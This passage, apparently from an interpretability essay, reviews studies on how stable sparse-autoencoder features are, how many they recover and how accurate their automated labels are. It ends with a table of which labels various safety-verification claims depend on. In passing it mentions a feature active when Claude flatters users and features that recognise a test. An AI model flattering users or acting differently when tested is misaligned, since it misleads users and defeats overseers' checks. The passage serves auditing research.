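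A later experiment makes this look less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Their autoencoders were smaller and their matching rule was looser, so the figure doesn't contradict the earlier ones. Removing features that almost never reappeared did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space each time, although the individual features differed.

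A small average effect is little reassurance about safety, however, because a mechanism that matters only in rare emergencies would also have little effect on average. The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%.

Autoencoders can miss most features even when their reconstructions are good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four designs they tested accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most frequent features.

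Even a complete list would not show what features do in combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features in a small Qwen model that they could suppress one at a time without harming its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the model produced sentence structures filled with placeholders. A strict test for placeholders flagged 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions. Someone who checked these features only individually would have concluded that none was necessary.

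### How accurate the labels are

With millions of features, people can't write the labels by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe how language models do it:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active words marked, and ask for a description.
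3. Give the description to a language model and ask it to pick out other passages or words that activate the feature.

The score measures how well the model does in the last step. The best version of the score correlated at 0.69 with human ratings of the labels. Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly were less accurate for weaker activations.

Many labels are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for 300 single units of a language model. Of the inputs that fitted a label, 64% activated the unit. The labels also missed half of the inputs that activated the units. The label "the years 2000 and 2001" could get a perfect score for a unit that responds only to "2000", because a test with ten examples may not include "2001". In an informal check of sparse autoencoder features, *Building Auditable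 AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about half had nearly perfect labels, while the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

A harder test is to write new text from the label and see whether it activates the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for three open models in *SAEExplainer*. Text based on GPT-5's labels activated the feature between 19% and 54% of the time, depending on the model and layer. A model they trained with feedback from the features' actual activations wrote better labels, which raised the range to between 27% and 58%. Sample text written from one feature's standard label, "coding syntax and elements related to web development", didn't activate the feature at all, but a sentence about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

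A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. The labels for their features often scored about as well as those for trained models, although the gap was clearer in the smallest models. A random network may preserve many of the regularities in text, so a feature that responds to one word gets an accurate label even if the network can do nothing useful with that word. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the scores didn't capture this difference. Korznikov and colleagues found that labels for autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

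The inputs that activate a feature may also be a poor guide to its effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in the Qwen model, which normally produced a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at one strength the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. In a Gemma model, suppressing a similar feature cleanly replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

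A label can be accurate without describing what a feature represents. Chalmers points out that Claude's "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters people, but that a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The label may describe the model's behavior rather than what any of its states is about. This is another reason to doubt the third premise, since a feature can be related to users and to flattery without representing either.

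Tools that translate activations into free text have similar problems. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) cites a finding that one such tool's output includes made-up details at a rate that further training doesn't reduce, so its developers recommend relying on recurring themes. Designing networks to be readable may help more. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), labels for a network in which only a few units are active at a time scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well and 0.5 for guessing.

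Errors in feature labels matter most for experiments that use a label to decide what to change, such as suppressing features labelled as recognising a test. They don't affect claims about the feature itself, such as how setting it to zero changes the output.

### Which labels each claim needs

Of the claims in the table, "no internal search" relies most on labels inside the network. Labeling the candidates that a search compares is manageable. In chess, an investigator needs only the engineers' labels for the moves, and can define the candidate for a move as an internal state that, when strengthened, makes the network choose that move. It is harder to say which distant outcome a score measures. An internal score that rises near the end of a CoinRun level could measure closeness to the coin, the wall or the end of the episode. A claim about how far ahead the search looks can still be definite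 if all the possible outcomes are equally distant. But if a score could measure either a user's approval now or the user's welfare next year, it is also indeterminate whether the search is myopic.

| Claim | Label it needs | Where the label attaches | Does the indeterminacy of goals carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search over distant outcomes | What counts as a candidate, and which outcomes the scores measure | Activations, with help from labels on outputs | Yes, for the outcomes, unless every reading gives the same horizon |
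| No mechanistic anomaly | Which examples people trust | The trusted set | No, but it may be indeterminate what counts as one mechanism |
| Failures are rare | Which outputs are catastrophic | Outputs, through the catastrophe detector | No, but the definition of catastrophe may be vague or wrong |
| Information is missing | The correct value of the variable for each input | The data used to test readers | No, if the claim names a class of readers; possibly, if it says that the network "does not represent" the variable |
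| Noninterference in the software around a model | Which data are secret or untrusted, and who may see each output | Inputs and outputs | No |
| Noninterference between paired prompts | Which differences between prompts should not matter | Pairs of inputs | No, but people may disagree about which pairs to include |
| Noninterference along chosen paths in a network | Which activations carry the forbidden information | Activations | Yes, if the same activations fit both a forbidden label and a permitted one |
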